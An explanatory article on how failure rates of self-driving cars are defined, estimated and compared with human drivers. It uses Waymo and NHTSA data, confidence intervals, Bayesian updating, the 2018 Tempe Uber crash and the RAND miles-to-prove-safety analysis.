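# Failure Rates in Automated Driving: What One Failure Shows, and How Error Rates Compare with Human Drivers

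## What does it mean that a driving system succeeds 99 times in 100?

The failure rate of a driving system is the number of times it fails divided by the amount of driving in which it could have failed. Researchers, regulators and the companies that make self-driving cars use such rates to compare the cars with human drivers. For example, if a car has crossed an intersection correctly 99 times and wrongly once, its failure rate there is 1 in 100, or 1%.

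To judge whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable, we need to know what counts as a failure, what counts as an attempt, and how many attempts there were. The failed crossing may have been a collision, a red light run on an empty street, or a three-second pause that annoyed the driver behind. The attempts here are crossings, but people quote the same kind of fraction for trips and for miles, and 1% per mile is a very different record from 1% per trip. 99 successes in 100 and 99,000 in 100,000 give the same rate, but the smaller sample has a much wider confidence interval (the range of rates compatible with the count).

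Exposure is the field's term for the total of attempts, meaning the driving in which a failure could have occurred, measured in miles, trips or crossings. This figure is often missing. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that happen while their automation is engaged. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports alone don't give a crash rate, because the companies need not report their miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside them can work out how often their cars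 crash.

### Who is driving

"Driving system" covers two sorts of product. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city, and no person supervises it. Supervised driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The usual labels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with numbered levels. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which people can buy in an ordinary car, are Level 2. (Formally, Level 3 cars also have automated driving systems. They drive themselves but may ask the person in the seat to take over, and IIHS describes them as very rare.)

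The same software mistake has different consequences in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car. If the software starts to run a red light in a Level 2 car, the driver brakes and the mistake shows up only as a takeover. In a Level 4 car, there is nobody to brake. A crash rate for a Level 2 car therefore measures the software and the driver together, while a takeover rate comes closer to measuring the software alone. One takeover in 100 crossings might be acceptable with an alert driver. But IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust these systems too much, so nobody can assume that the driver will catch the one mistake in 100.

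### From trips to miles

If each attempt is an unsupervised 10-mile trip and each failure is a crash, a system that fails 1 time in 100 crashes once every 1,000 miles. That is 1,000 crashes per million miles, the usual unit in this field.

The comparable US figure for human drivers is about 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. The inputs are on Waymo's safety data page, which lists 10,528,849 crashed vehicles in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles. The mileage matches the 3,196 billion in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2022* (2024). Police-reported crashes rose 3.5% in 2023, according to NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025), which is too little to affect the comparison. The system that gets 99 trips in 100 right therefore crashes about 300 times as often as human drivers do.

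At 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, a human driver has one on about 1 in 30,000 ten-mile trips, and completes about 99.997% of them without one. A system with a 99% success rate has a failure rate about 300 times the human crash rate, although the two success rates differ by only about one percentage point.

Police reports miss many scraped bumpers, and the 1 trip in 100 might include every scrape, so counting unreported human crashes narrows the gap. The US National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that 22.8 million vehicles were in crashes in 2022, including unreported ones, or about 7 per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers by two university transport institutes, which estimated a much higher rate of one crash of any kind per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. That estimate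 uses some assumptions that the paper regards as non-conservative. Even compared with 65 per million, a system that crashes on 1 trip in 100 crashes about 15 times as often.

The same study put the rate of crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, defined as any impact at 5 mph or more, at one per 85,027 miles, or about 12 per million. The rate for human drivers is therefore 65, 12, 7 or 3.3 per million miles, depending on the crashes counted and the drivers studied. A comparison that uses one definition for the machine and another for people can be wrong by a factor of twenty.

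### When the failure is not a crash

The word "crash" can cover very minor events. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in any damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's impact. The current version of the order exempts some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, but older reports include very small events. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which the automation was engaged and judged that only 22% were serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police.

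Many failures involve no contact. In a 2024 decision, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services in the state, described "stoppage events" as situations where cars have stopped and are not moving when they should be. It settled on a threshold of two minutes for a car that cannot proceed without outside help. In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) pointed out that without an expert reviewing each stop, nobody can be sure that the car needed the help it got.

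A success rate of 99 in 100 may be quite ordinary if failure means needing remote help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the company's California filings for July to September 2026 to count 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo car, about 4 for every 100 rides. By that measure, a system that succeeded on 99 rides in 100 would be doing better than this fleet. Over the same three months, the fleet had 201 collisions of any severity, about 1 per 20,000 rides.

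The table converts both of Hubbard's figures and the nationwide injury and airbag rates from Waymo's data page into ten-mile trips. The nationwide rates cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) through June 2026.

| What counts as a failure | Failures per million miles | One failure in about this many 10-mile trips |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with remote help (California, Q3 2026) | 4,900 | 20 |
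| Any contact, however minor (California, Q3 2026) | 6.0 | 17,000 |
| Crash with any reported injury (all cities) | 0.67 | 150,000 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle (all cities) | 0.29 | 345,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (all cities) | 0.01 | 10 million |

All five rows describe one company's cars. Anyone who quotes a single success rate for them has picked a row.

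Converting a failure rate per trip into one per mile depends on whether the miles a taxi drives without passengers are counted. Waymo's California rides averaged 4.25 miles in that quarter, but the fleet drove 33.3 million miles to deliver 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles per ride. A failure on 1 ride in 100 is therefore about 2,350 per million miles with a passenger aboard, but about 1,230 per million miles driven in total. The choice between rides and miles also affects trends. Collisions fell from 291 in the previous quarter to 201, while miles rose 18% and rides fell 3%. Hubbard puts the improvement per ride at roughly 29%; per mile it is a little over 40%. Both figures are valid, but the per-ride figure is closer to what a passenger wants to know, while the per-mile figure is more relevant to pedestrians, who can also be hit by an empty car.

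### From crossings to trips

The rate for the car in the opening example was per crossing, and a trip contains many crossings. If each crossing goes right with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 crossings on a trip go right is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, so nearly one trip in five contains a failure. Someone who makes ten such trips in a working week has about a 13% chance of a week without a failure. In general, with a failure probability $p$ per crossing and $n$ independent crossings, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small.

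A success rate measured per crossing therefore has to be much higher than one measured per trip to represent the same level of safety. If a ten-mile trip includes 20 crossings and, unrealistically, every crash happens at an intersection, a system would have to crash no more than once in about 600,000 crossings to match the human figure of 1 police-reported crash in 30,000 trips. Under the same assumptions, a system that crashed on 1 crossing in 100 would have 20,000 crashes per million miles, while one that crashed on 1 trip in 100 would have 1,000, yet both could be advertised as 99% successful.

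The 82% figure assumes that failures at different crossings are independent, and often they are not. Suppose five commuters each cross 20 intersections, with no overlap between their routes, and the car always fails at one of the 100 intersections, perhaps because a tree hides the signal, but never at the others. The car still succeeds at 99% of crossings, and about 80% of trips have no failure, close to what the formula predicts. But one commuter sees a failure every day and the other four never see one.

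When the crossings on a trip share conditions, the result can be much further from the formula. Suppose the car fails only in heavy rain, which falls on 1 trip in 20, and that in this rain it fails at 1 crossing in 5. The average success rate per crossing is again 99%, but about 95% of trips have no failures, and almost every trip in the rain has at least one.

Real collisions do cluster. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of the California filings, shows that five hotspots, all in San Francisco County, accounted for 26 of Waymo's 266 collisions in the last quarter of 2025. The public filings redact the number of trips in each area, so the hotspots may just be where the cars drive most, rather than where driving is most dangerous. And 42% of the collisions there involved picking up or dropping off passengers, which a rate per crossing would not count.

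The clearest case of failures with a common cause is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer, which usually comes quickly. From about 5 pm, requests came in faster than staff could handle them, some cars were left waiting at intersections, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Waymo told the state commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

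Dividing 1,593 by roughly 7,000 does not give a failure rate, because the stops include cars stuck in ordinary traffic and cars held up by other drivers. The stops were also not independent. Each waiting car lengthened the queue for the rest, and the cars got in each other's way on the street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that images from that day showed some robotaxis blocking others. Multiplying a normal week's per-crossing failure rate by the number of crossings would therefore not have predicted what happened that evening.

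Suppose the car gets its hundredth crossing wrong. Finding out how often it fails requires a count of attempts, and finding out why it failed this time requires a reconstruction of that crossing. Finding out whether a human driver would have done better requires a record of human driving on the same kind of road, with the same definition of failure.

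## What does one failure tell us about the failure rate?

If a car fails one crossing in 100, its observed failure rate is 1%, but its true rate may be quite different. The true rate is the share of crossings that would fail if the same car, with the same software, made the same kind of crossing a very large number of times. A car with a true rate of 0.5% or 2% will often fail exactly once in 100 crossings by chance.

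The binomial model puts a number on "often". It treats each crossing as an independent trial with the same failure probability $p$. Any particular sequence of one failure and 99 successes has probability $p(1-p)^{99}$, and the failure could have come at any of the 100 crossings, so

$$\Pr(\text{1 failure in 100}) = 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99}$$

The probability of exactly one failure in 100 independent trials is 37% if the true failure rate is 1%, 9% if it is 0.1%, and 3% if it is 5%.

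Real driving fits the model only roughly, because failures cluster. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the same model with miles in place of crossings. They concede that its assumptions may not hold, but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. An essay on the website Driverless Future is more critical, noting that developers respond to a failure by changing the software, which alters the rate people are trying to estimate. The model is therefore more reliable for one software version over a few weeks than for a fleet's whole history.

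### Which rates fit the count

The standard "exact" 95% interval for a count like this is the Clopper-Pearson interval. For 1 failure in 100 attempts, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the lower rate, a car would fail at least once in 100 attempts only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, it would fail at most once only 2.5% of the time. So this car might fail as often as 1 crossing in 18 or as rarely as 1 in 4,000.

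The 95% describes the method, not the chance that the true rate lies in this range. If many people each counted 100 crossings and worked out an interval in this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether this interval is one of them. Bayesian methods can give a probability for the rate itself, but they require some opinion about the rate before the count. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two kinds of "confidence" have "radically different meanings", even though people base decisions on both.

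The rates inside the interval don't all fit the data equally well. A true rate of 1% makes the observed count about 15 times as probable as a rate at either end does. The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't widen if the observer went out only on dry days or if the company updated the software halfway through.

| Failures | Attempts | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
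| 0 | 100 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0003% to 0.06% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% |

If the number of attempts rises from 100 to 10,000 and there is still only one failure, the interval moves down a hundredfold, but its upper end remains about 200 times its lower end. The relative precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of failures, so a good system's failure rate is hard to estimate precisely because the system rarely fails.

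### How far one failure should move an opinion

One failure is evidence about the failure rate, though it leaves a wide range of rates open. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under another. The probability of exactly 1 failure in 100 trials is about 37% if the failure rate is 1% and about 9% if it is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is about 4 in favor of the 1% rate. The likelihood ratio for a 1% rate over a 5% rate is about 12.

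The factor of 4 combines the effects of the failure and the 99 successes. A failure is ten times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%, so the failure alone multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 10. The 99 successes are about 2.5 times as probable at 0.1%, so they divide those odds by about 2.5. Someone who hears only about the failure will therefore overestimate the odds in favour of 1% by a factor of about 2.5. With 999 successes instead of 99, the evidence would favour the 0.1% rate by about 800 to 1.

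To get from a likelihood ratio to a probability, take someone who starts out 80% sure that the car's failure rate is 0.1%, gives 15% to a rate of 1% and 5% to a rate of 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the probability of the observation under that rate and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

- 0.1%: 0.80 × 0.091 = 0.072, which becomes 56%
- 1%: 0.15 × 0.370 = 0.055, which becomes 43%
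- 5%: 0.05 × 0.031 = 0.002, which becomes 1%

The count has moved this person from fairly confident to unsure. But the average failure rate they expect has barely changed, from 0.48% to 0.54%, because the 99 successes have almost ruled out a 5% rate. If they had started by giving each of the three rates an equal chance, they would have ended at 18%, 75% and 6%. With so few failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting opinion.

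Zhao and colleagues consider this dependence dangerous for safety-critical systems, because few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. They propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, plus a lower limit on the rate any real system could achieve. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable conclusion.

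With a floor of 0.01%, the worst case puts 90% of the probability at a failure rate of 0.01% and the remaining 10% at 1%. Under that prior, one failure in 100 cuts the confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% from 90% to 19%. If the 90% sat at 0.1% instead, the confidence would fall only to 69%. Both priors fit what the assessor said, so the confidence after one failure depends heavily on how the 90% is distributed at or below 0.1%, which the assessor probably never thought about.

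*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the method to an assessor who knows how many failures occurred but not which type each one was. Here too the worst prior has just two points. Where the guaranteed confidence isn't simply zero, it has the form

$$\frac{aL_2}{aL_2+(1-a)L_1}$$

where $a$ is the prior confidence, $L_2$ is the probability of the data at the favourable point and $L_1$ is their probability at the unfavourable one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating between two hypotheses, which means that the likelihood ratio does all the work.

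### Failures that reach the news

All of this assumes that somebody decided to watch 100 crossings and then reported what happened. But people usually hear about failures from things like a video of a driverless car stuck on tram tracks, which was shared because it shows a failure. Few people post videos of uneventful drives.

Suppose driverless fleets make 100,000 drives a day in total, and someone films and posts every bad failure. The chance of at least one video in a given week is 99.9% if 1 drive in 100,000 goes badly, and practically 100% if 1 in 1,000 does. Seeing a video this week therefore shows that such failures can happen, but it is almost no evidence about which rate is right (the likelihood ratio is 1.001). The number of videos would be informative, since the lower rate would produce about 7 a week and the higher rate about 700, but only to someone who also knew the number of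 drives and the share of failures that get filmed.

Official crash reports can mislead in the same way. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most US crash reports on Level 2 systems involve Teslas, and attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

The same argument applies to a filmed success. Suppose a company posts a video of its car making a difficult unprotected left turn that the car manages only 20% of the time. If the crew tries up to 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 98.8%. For a car that nearly always succeeds, the chance is about 100%. The video therefore shows that the car can make the turn, but is little evidence of how often it does. A single attempt announced in advance would be better evidence, but still weak, because a success would favour a 99% success rate over a 50% one by only about 2 to 1.

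Crashes by human drivers are much less likely to reach the news than crashes by automated vehicles. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Techdirt's *Pedestrian Deaths By Car In Phoenix Area Last Week* counted 11 such deaths in the area that week. The other ten got far less attention. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made the same comparison for the whole country in *Uber's fatal crash* (2018), noting that about 100 other people died in crashes on the day of the Tempe crash.

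Commentators also overread single events in the machine's favour. FreightWaves' *It's happened*, an article about the Tempe crash, held that autonomous vehicles were by and large already safer than human-driven ones. Its evidence was that the first death with Tesla's Autopilot came after 130 million miles, against an average of one death per 84.7 million miles in the US. At the average rate, 130 million miles would bring about 1.5 deaths, and the chance of seeing one or none is 55%. The exact interval for the Autopilot figure runs from about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, with the national average of about 1.2 well inside it. (Autopilot is also supervised driver assistance, so there was a human driver in the loop the whole time.)

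### A death in the first few million miles

One failure can be strong evidence against a claim that failures are extremely rare. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the US death rate at about one per 100 million miles driven. It takes hundreds of millions of miles to confirm a rate that low, but a single death early on can cast doubt on it.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Nobody seems to have published the fleet's exact mileage on that date, but company figures allow an estimate. The fleet passed 1 million autonomous miles about a year after Uber's first rides in Pittsburgh, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*. By January 2018 the total was over 2 million, according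 to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber Selects NVIDIA Technology to Power Its Self-Driving Fleets* (2018). Interaksyon's *Nvidia partners with Uber, Volkswagen in self-driving technology* (2018) reported that the latest million had taken 100 days.

At 10,000 miles a day, the fleet would have driven another 700,000 miles in the ten weeks from early January to the crash, for a total of about 2.7 million, or roughly 3 million. Streetsblog California's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018) reports that the fleet had reached 2 million miles by September, which doesn't fit the company's own figures.

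At one death per 100 million miles, a fleet should expect 0.03 deaths in 3 million miles, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-e^{-0.03}\approx 3\%$$

The result isn't very sensitive to the inputs. Using the 2016 average of one death per 86 million miles, quoted by Streetsblog California, raises the chance to 3.4%. Brian Smith, an engineer with a NASA address, gave a much slower pace of 20,000 miles a week in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), a message to a system-safety mailing list. At that pace, the total would be 2.2 million miles and the chance about 2.2% to 2.5%.

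A fleet as safe as the average human driver would have had roughly a 1 in 30 chance of a death within 3 million miles. This is not the same as a 1 in 30 chance that the fleet was that safe. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have been about 7.6 times as likely to have one death in that distance. Someone who thought these two levels of danger equally likely before the crash should have been about 88% sure of the higher one afterwards.

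The evidence against bolder safety claims is much stronger. Zhao and colleagues mention engineering goals of being 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average human driver. If Uber's fleet had been 100 times safer, the chance of a death in 3 million miles would have been 3 in 10,000.

Nobody can tell from one death how much more dangerous the fleet was than human drivers. The simple estimate is 33 deaths per 100 million miles, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 186, which just includes the human average. Brian Smith did a similar calculation using the 485,000 miles that driverless cars had covered in California in 2017, and got a rate about 200 times the human one. He then asked the list whether one death was too few for a reliable estimate. It was, and the miles came from other cars in another state. Bryant Walker Smith's view that the death "may not tell us much statistically, but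 neither is it reassuring" seems about right for the count alone.

If another company's test car had killed someone first, people would be doing this calculation with that company's miles. The chance that some company's fleet would have an early death is therefore higher than the chance that Uber's would. If the whole industry had driven 10 million miles by the time of the Uber crash, that chance would be about 10%.

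However, the car had an operator whose job was to take over in an emergency. Operators presumably prevented some crashes that the software would have caused, so the software alone was probably more dangerous than the fleet's record suggests.

### A failure with a known mechanism

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last six seconds before impact. We can learn far more about the software from that reconstruction than from a count of one death in 3 million miles.

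The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the label changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

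The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After that second, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in such cases the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

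This was a flaw in the design, and the same software ran on the rest of Uber's fleet of these Volvos. To see how that changes the estimate, split the failure rate into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(\text{situation arises}) \times \Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{situation})$$

Once investigators know the mechanism, the second factor is clearly high for any pedestrian whose label keeps changing, unless the operator steps in. The flaw can still look very rare, because the fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times with one death. How often a pedestrian's label keeps changing remains uncertain, but engineers can study that in ordinary driving logs without waiting for another death. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves.

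The Uber fleet's smaller crashes gave little warning of the fatal one in Tempe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. *Driverless Future* argues that a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably good at avoiding fatal ones too. That may be true on average, and it would make safety much quicker to measure. Tempe is a counterexample, because any number of rear-end bumps can happen without revealing a fault in tracking people who cross mid-block.

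Knowing why a failure happened can also make the old failure count obsolete, because engineers can fix the cause. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and to stop delaying the brakes. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a September 2018 version, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the fault was gone, but Uber ran the replay itself and tested only one scene, so it is weak evidence about any other faults.

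Researchers can also look for such mechanisms. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searched simulations of a commercial driving planner for collisions and extracted the patterns the collisions shared. Those patterns caused collisions again in identical and similar scenarios. A failure that recurs like this is much more informative than a count of 1 in 100. Often, though, engineers can't reproduce a failure.

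### Which class of drives?

The Tempe calculation used all of Uber's autonomous miles, but the drive that killed Herzberg also belongs to other groups of drives, and each group gives a different rate.

| Group of drives | Deaths and miles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All driving in the US | about 1 per 100 million | 1 |
| Uber's test fleet, everywhere | 1 in about 3 million | 33 |
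| Uber's test fleet on that route | 1 in about 560,000 | 180 |
| That operator's laps of that route | 1 in about 830 | 120,000 |
| All northbound traffic on that stretch of road, previous ten years | 0 pedestrian deaths in about 8 million | 0 |

(The last row assumes that traffic was steady at 16,800 vehicles a day over about 700 feet of road.)

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), says it arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. People used to think it affected only frequentists, who define probability as a frequency in some group. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief. If he is right, there is no single probability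 that this particular drive would end in a death until someone specifies the group.

The traditional advice, from Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This helps with the table, where 830 miles are plainly too few for reliable statistics. But it doesn't help when two narrow classes give different failure rates. A night-time drive on a familiar route is both a night drive and a drive on that route, and there may be no data on night drives on that route.

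In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed treating the choice between classes as a problem of statistical model selection. According to a University of Kent blog post, the main tool he discusses is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. The approach is attractive because different people would choose between classes consistently.

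AIC works badly with one failure, though. Suppose the failure in the 100 crossings happened in the rain. If 20 of the crossings were in the rain, separate rates for wet and dry crossings have a lower, and so better, AIC than a single rate (11.9 against 13.2). If 50 were in the rain, the single rate has the lower AIC. Splitting off any group of at most 37 crossings that includes the failure lowers the AIC, and someone who looks after the event can always find such a group, such as crossings on Tuesdays or behind a white van. AIC is meant for large samples and for classes that people choose before they see the result.

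Another reply is to treat the probability of a single case as a degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects a version of this that the philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed for medicine. A doctor who holds a degree of belief about one patient must still decide which objective facts should inform it, which is the original problem again. A passenger wondering about the risk of tonight's ride faces the same problem.

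Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making predictions about many cases at once. When two models disagree about a large group of drives, a company that makes millions of drives can check both against what happened in that group and correct whichever is wrong. This doesn't solve the problem of estimating the probability for a single drive.

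Hájek himself thinks probability is always relative to a condition, so there is no single number to find. He concedes that this leaves open which condition should guide a decision. Some engineers now include the condition in their definitions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) defines a driving system's failure probability only relative to a particular mix of scenarios, so the same car can have different probabilities in different operating areas.

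A car's failure rate can depend heavily on where it drives. Suppose a car fails at 0.1% of easy crossings and 9.1% of hard ones. In a district where 10% of the crossings are hard, it fails 1% of the time. If the company moves it, unchanged, to a district where half are hard, it fails 4.6% of the time.

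## How many miles does it take to know a failure rate?

Each crossing goes either right or wrong, which is why the binomial model suits crossings. Crashes per mile need a slightly different model, because a mile isn't an attempt in the same sense. Researchers usually use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of a particular number of events when the events happen independently and at a constant average rate. A fleet that crashes at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile should expect $\lambda m$ crashes in $m$ miles, and the probability of exactly $k$ crashes is

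$$\Pr(k)=\frac{(\lambda m)^k\,e^{-\lambda m}}{k!}$$

When failures are rare, the Poisson model gives almost the same probabilities as the binomial model. For 100 crossings and a failure rate of 1%, both give a 37% chance of exactly one failure.

### Miles without a failure

With $k=0$ the formula reduces to $e^{-\lambda m}$, the chance that a fleet with failure rate $\lambda$ gets through $m$ miles without a failure. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, and statisticians say they have 95% confidence in that limit. For a general confidence level $C$, setting $e^{-\lambda m}$ equal to $1-C$ and solving for $m$ gives

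$$m=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so a fleet has to drive about $3N$ miles without a failure to show that failures happen no more than once in $N$ miles. This is called the "rule of three". At 99% confidence, the fleet has to drive about $4.6N$ miles without a failure.

(For 100 clean crossings the rule gives an upper limit of 3%, whereas the table in the previous section has 3.6%. That table uses two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.)

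A fleet that has a failure along the way can still support the claim, but it must drive more miles. To show the same limit at 95% confidence, it needs $4.7N$ miles with one failure, $6.3N$ with two, and $7.8N$ with three.

### The RAND study

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

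A clean record is the case that takes the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure the rate of a fleet that does have failures. The 95% margin of error on a count of $x$ failures is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ as a fraction of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 failures. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths.

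Proving an improvement over human drivers is even harder. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. After about 5 billion miles, a study has only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This chance is the study's statistical power, and raising it to the conventional 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is 5%, that rises to 215 billion miles.

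| Miles needed to... | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no worse than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a 20% improvement on it, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures in the table are for 95% confidence. The columns differ because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

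Kalra and Paddock converted the miles into years by imagining 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph, or 21.9 million miles a year. The three figures for deaths become 12.5 years, 400 years and about 500 years. This fleet was larger than any real one they knew of. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles from 2009 to 2015, with 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe before releasing them.

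The arithmetic still holds, but the fleets are now much larger. Waymo, which began as Google's project, was driving over 4 million miles a week by March 2026. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, 8.8 billion about 42 years, and 11 billion about 53 years.

Forecasts of how long this takes can go out of date quickly. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman used the rule of three to estimate that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match average human drivers, assuming 50,000 rides a week of 5 to 7 miles each. At 4 million miles a week, the 300 million miles his estimate required would take about 17 months. His other caveat, about software updates, has held up better and is discussed below.

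However, most of the miles that made this possible were commercial miles with passengers aboard. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove before it sold any rides, and companies can still prove very little about deaths at that stage.

Their formula for the miles needed to prove an improvement is also inaccurate when the improvement is large, because it uses a normal approximation that they recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need. The exact Poisson calculation gives 578 million miles, with no more than two deaths. Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove than small ones, but still hundreds of millions.

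### Three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles

The number of miles needed depends heavily on the severity of the crash. Waymo drove 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, and its safety page lists 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. The page rounds its crash rates, but we can calculate from these two figures that Waymo had 3 such crashes, against about 58 for the benchmark. According to the city figures, one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

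For a count of 3 crashes, the exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.62 to 8.77 expected crashes. Dividing both ends by 271.3 gives the limits in the table's last row.

| Outcome | Crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.032 |

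Every row covers the same fleet and miles. The upper end of the interval is about a third higher than the lower end for injuries of any kind, but 14 times higher for serious injuries. So we know the rate of ordinary injury crashes quite well, but the rate of serious ones only to within about an order of magnitude.

The count of three may also be slightly too low. Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports, to match the human benchmark, and gets those reports through public records requests. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown" (Waymo, 2025). Even if the true count were six, the upper end of the interval would be 0.048, far below the benchmark of 0.21.

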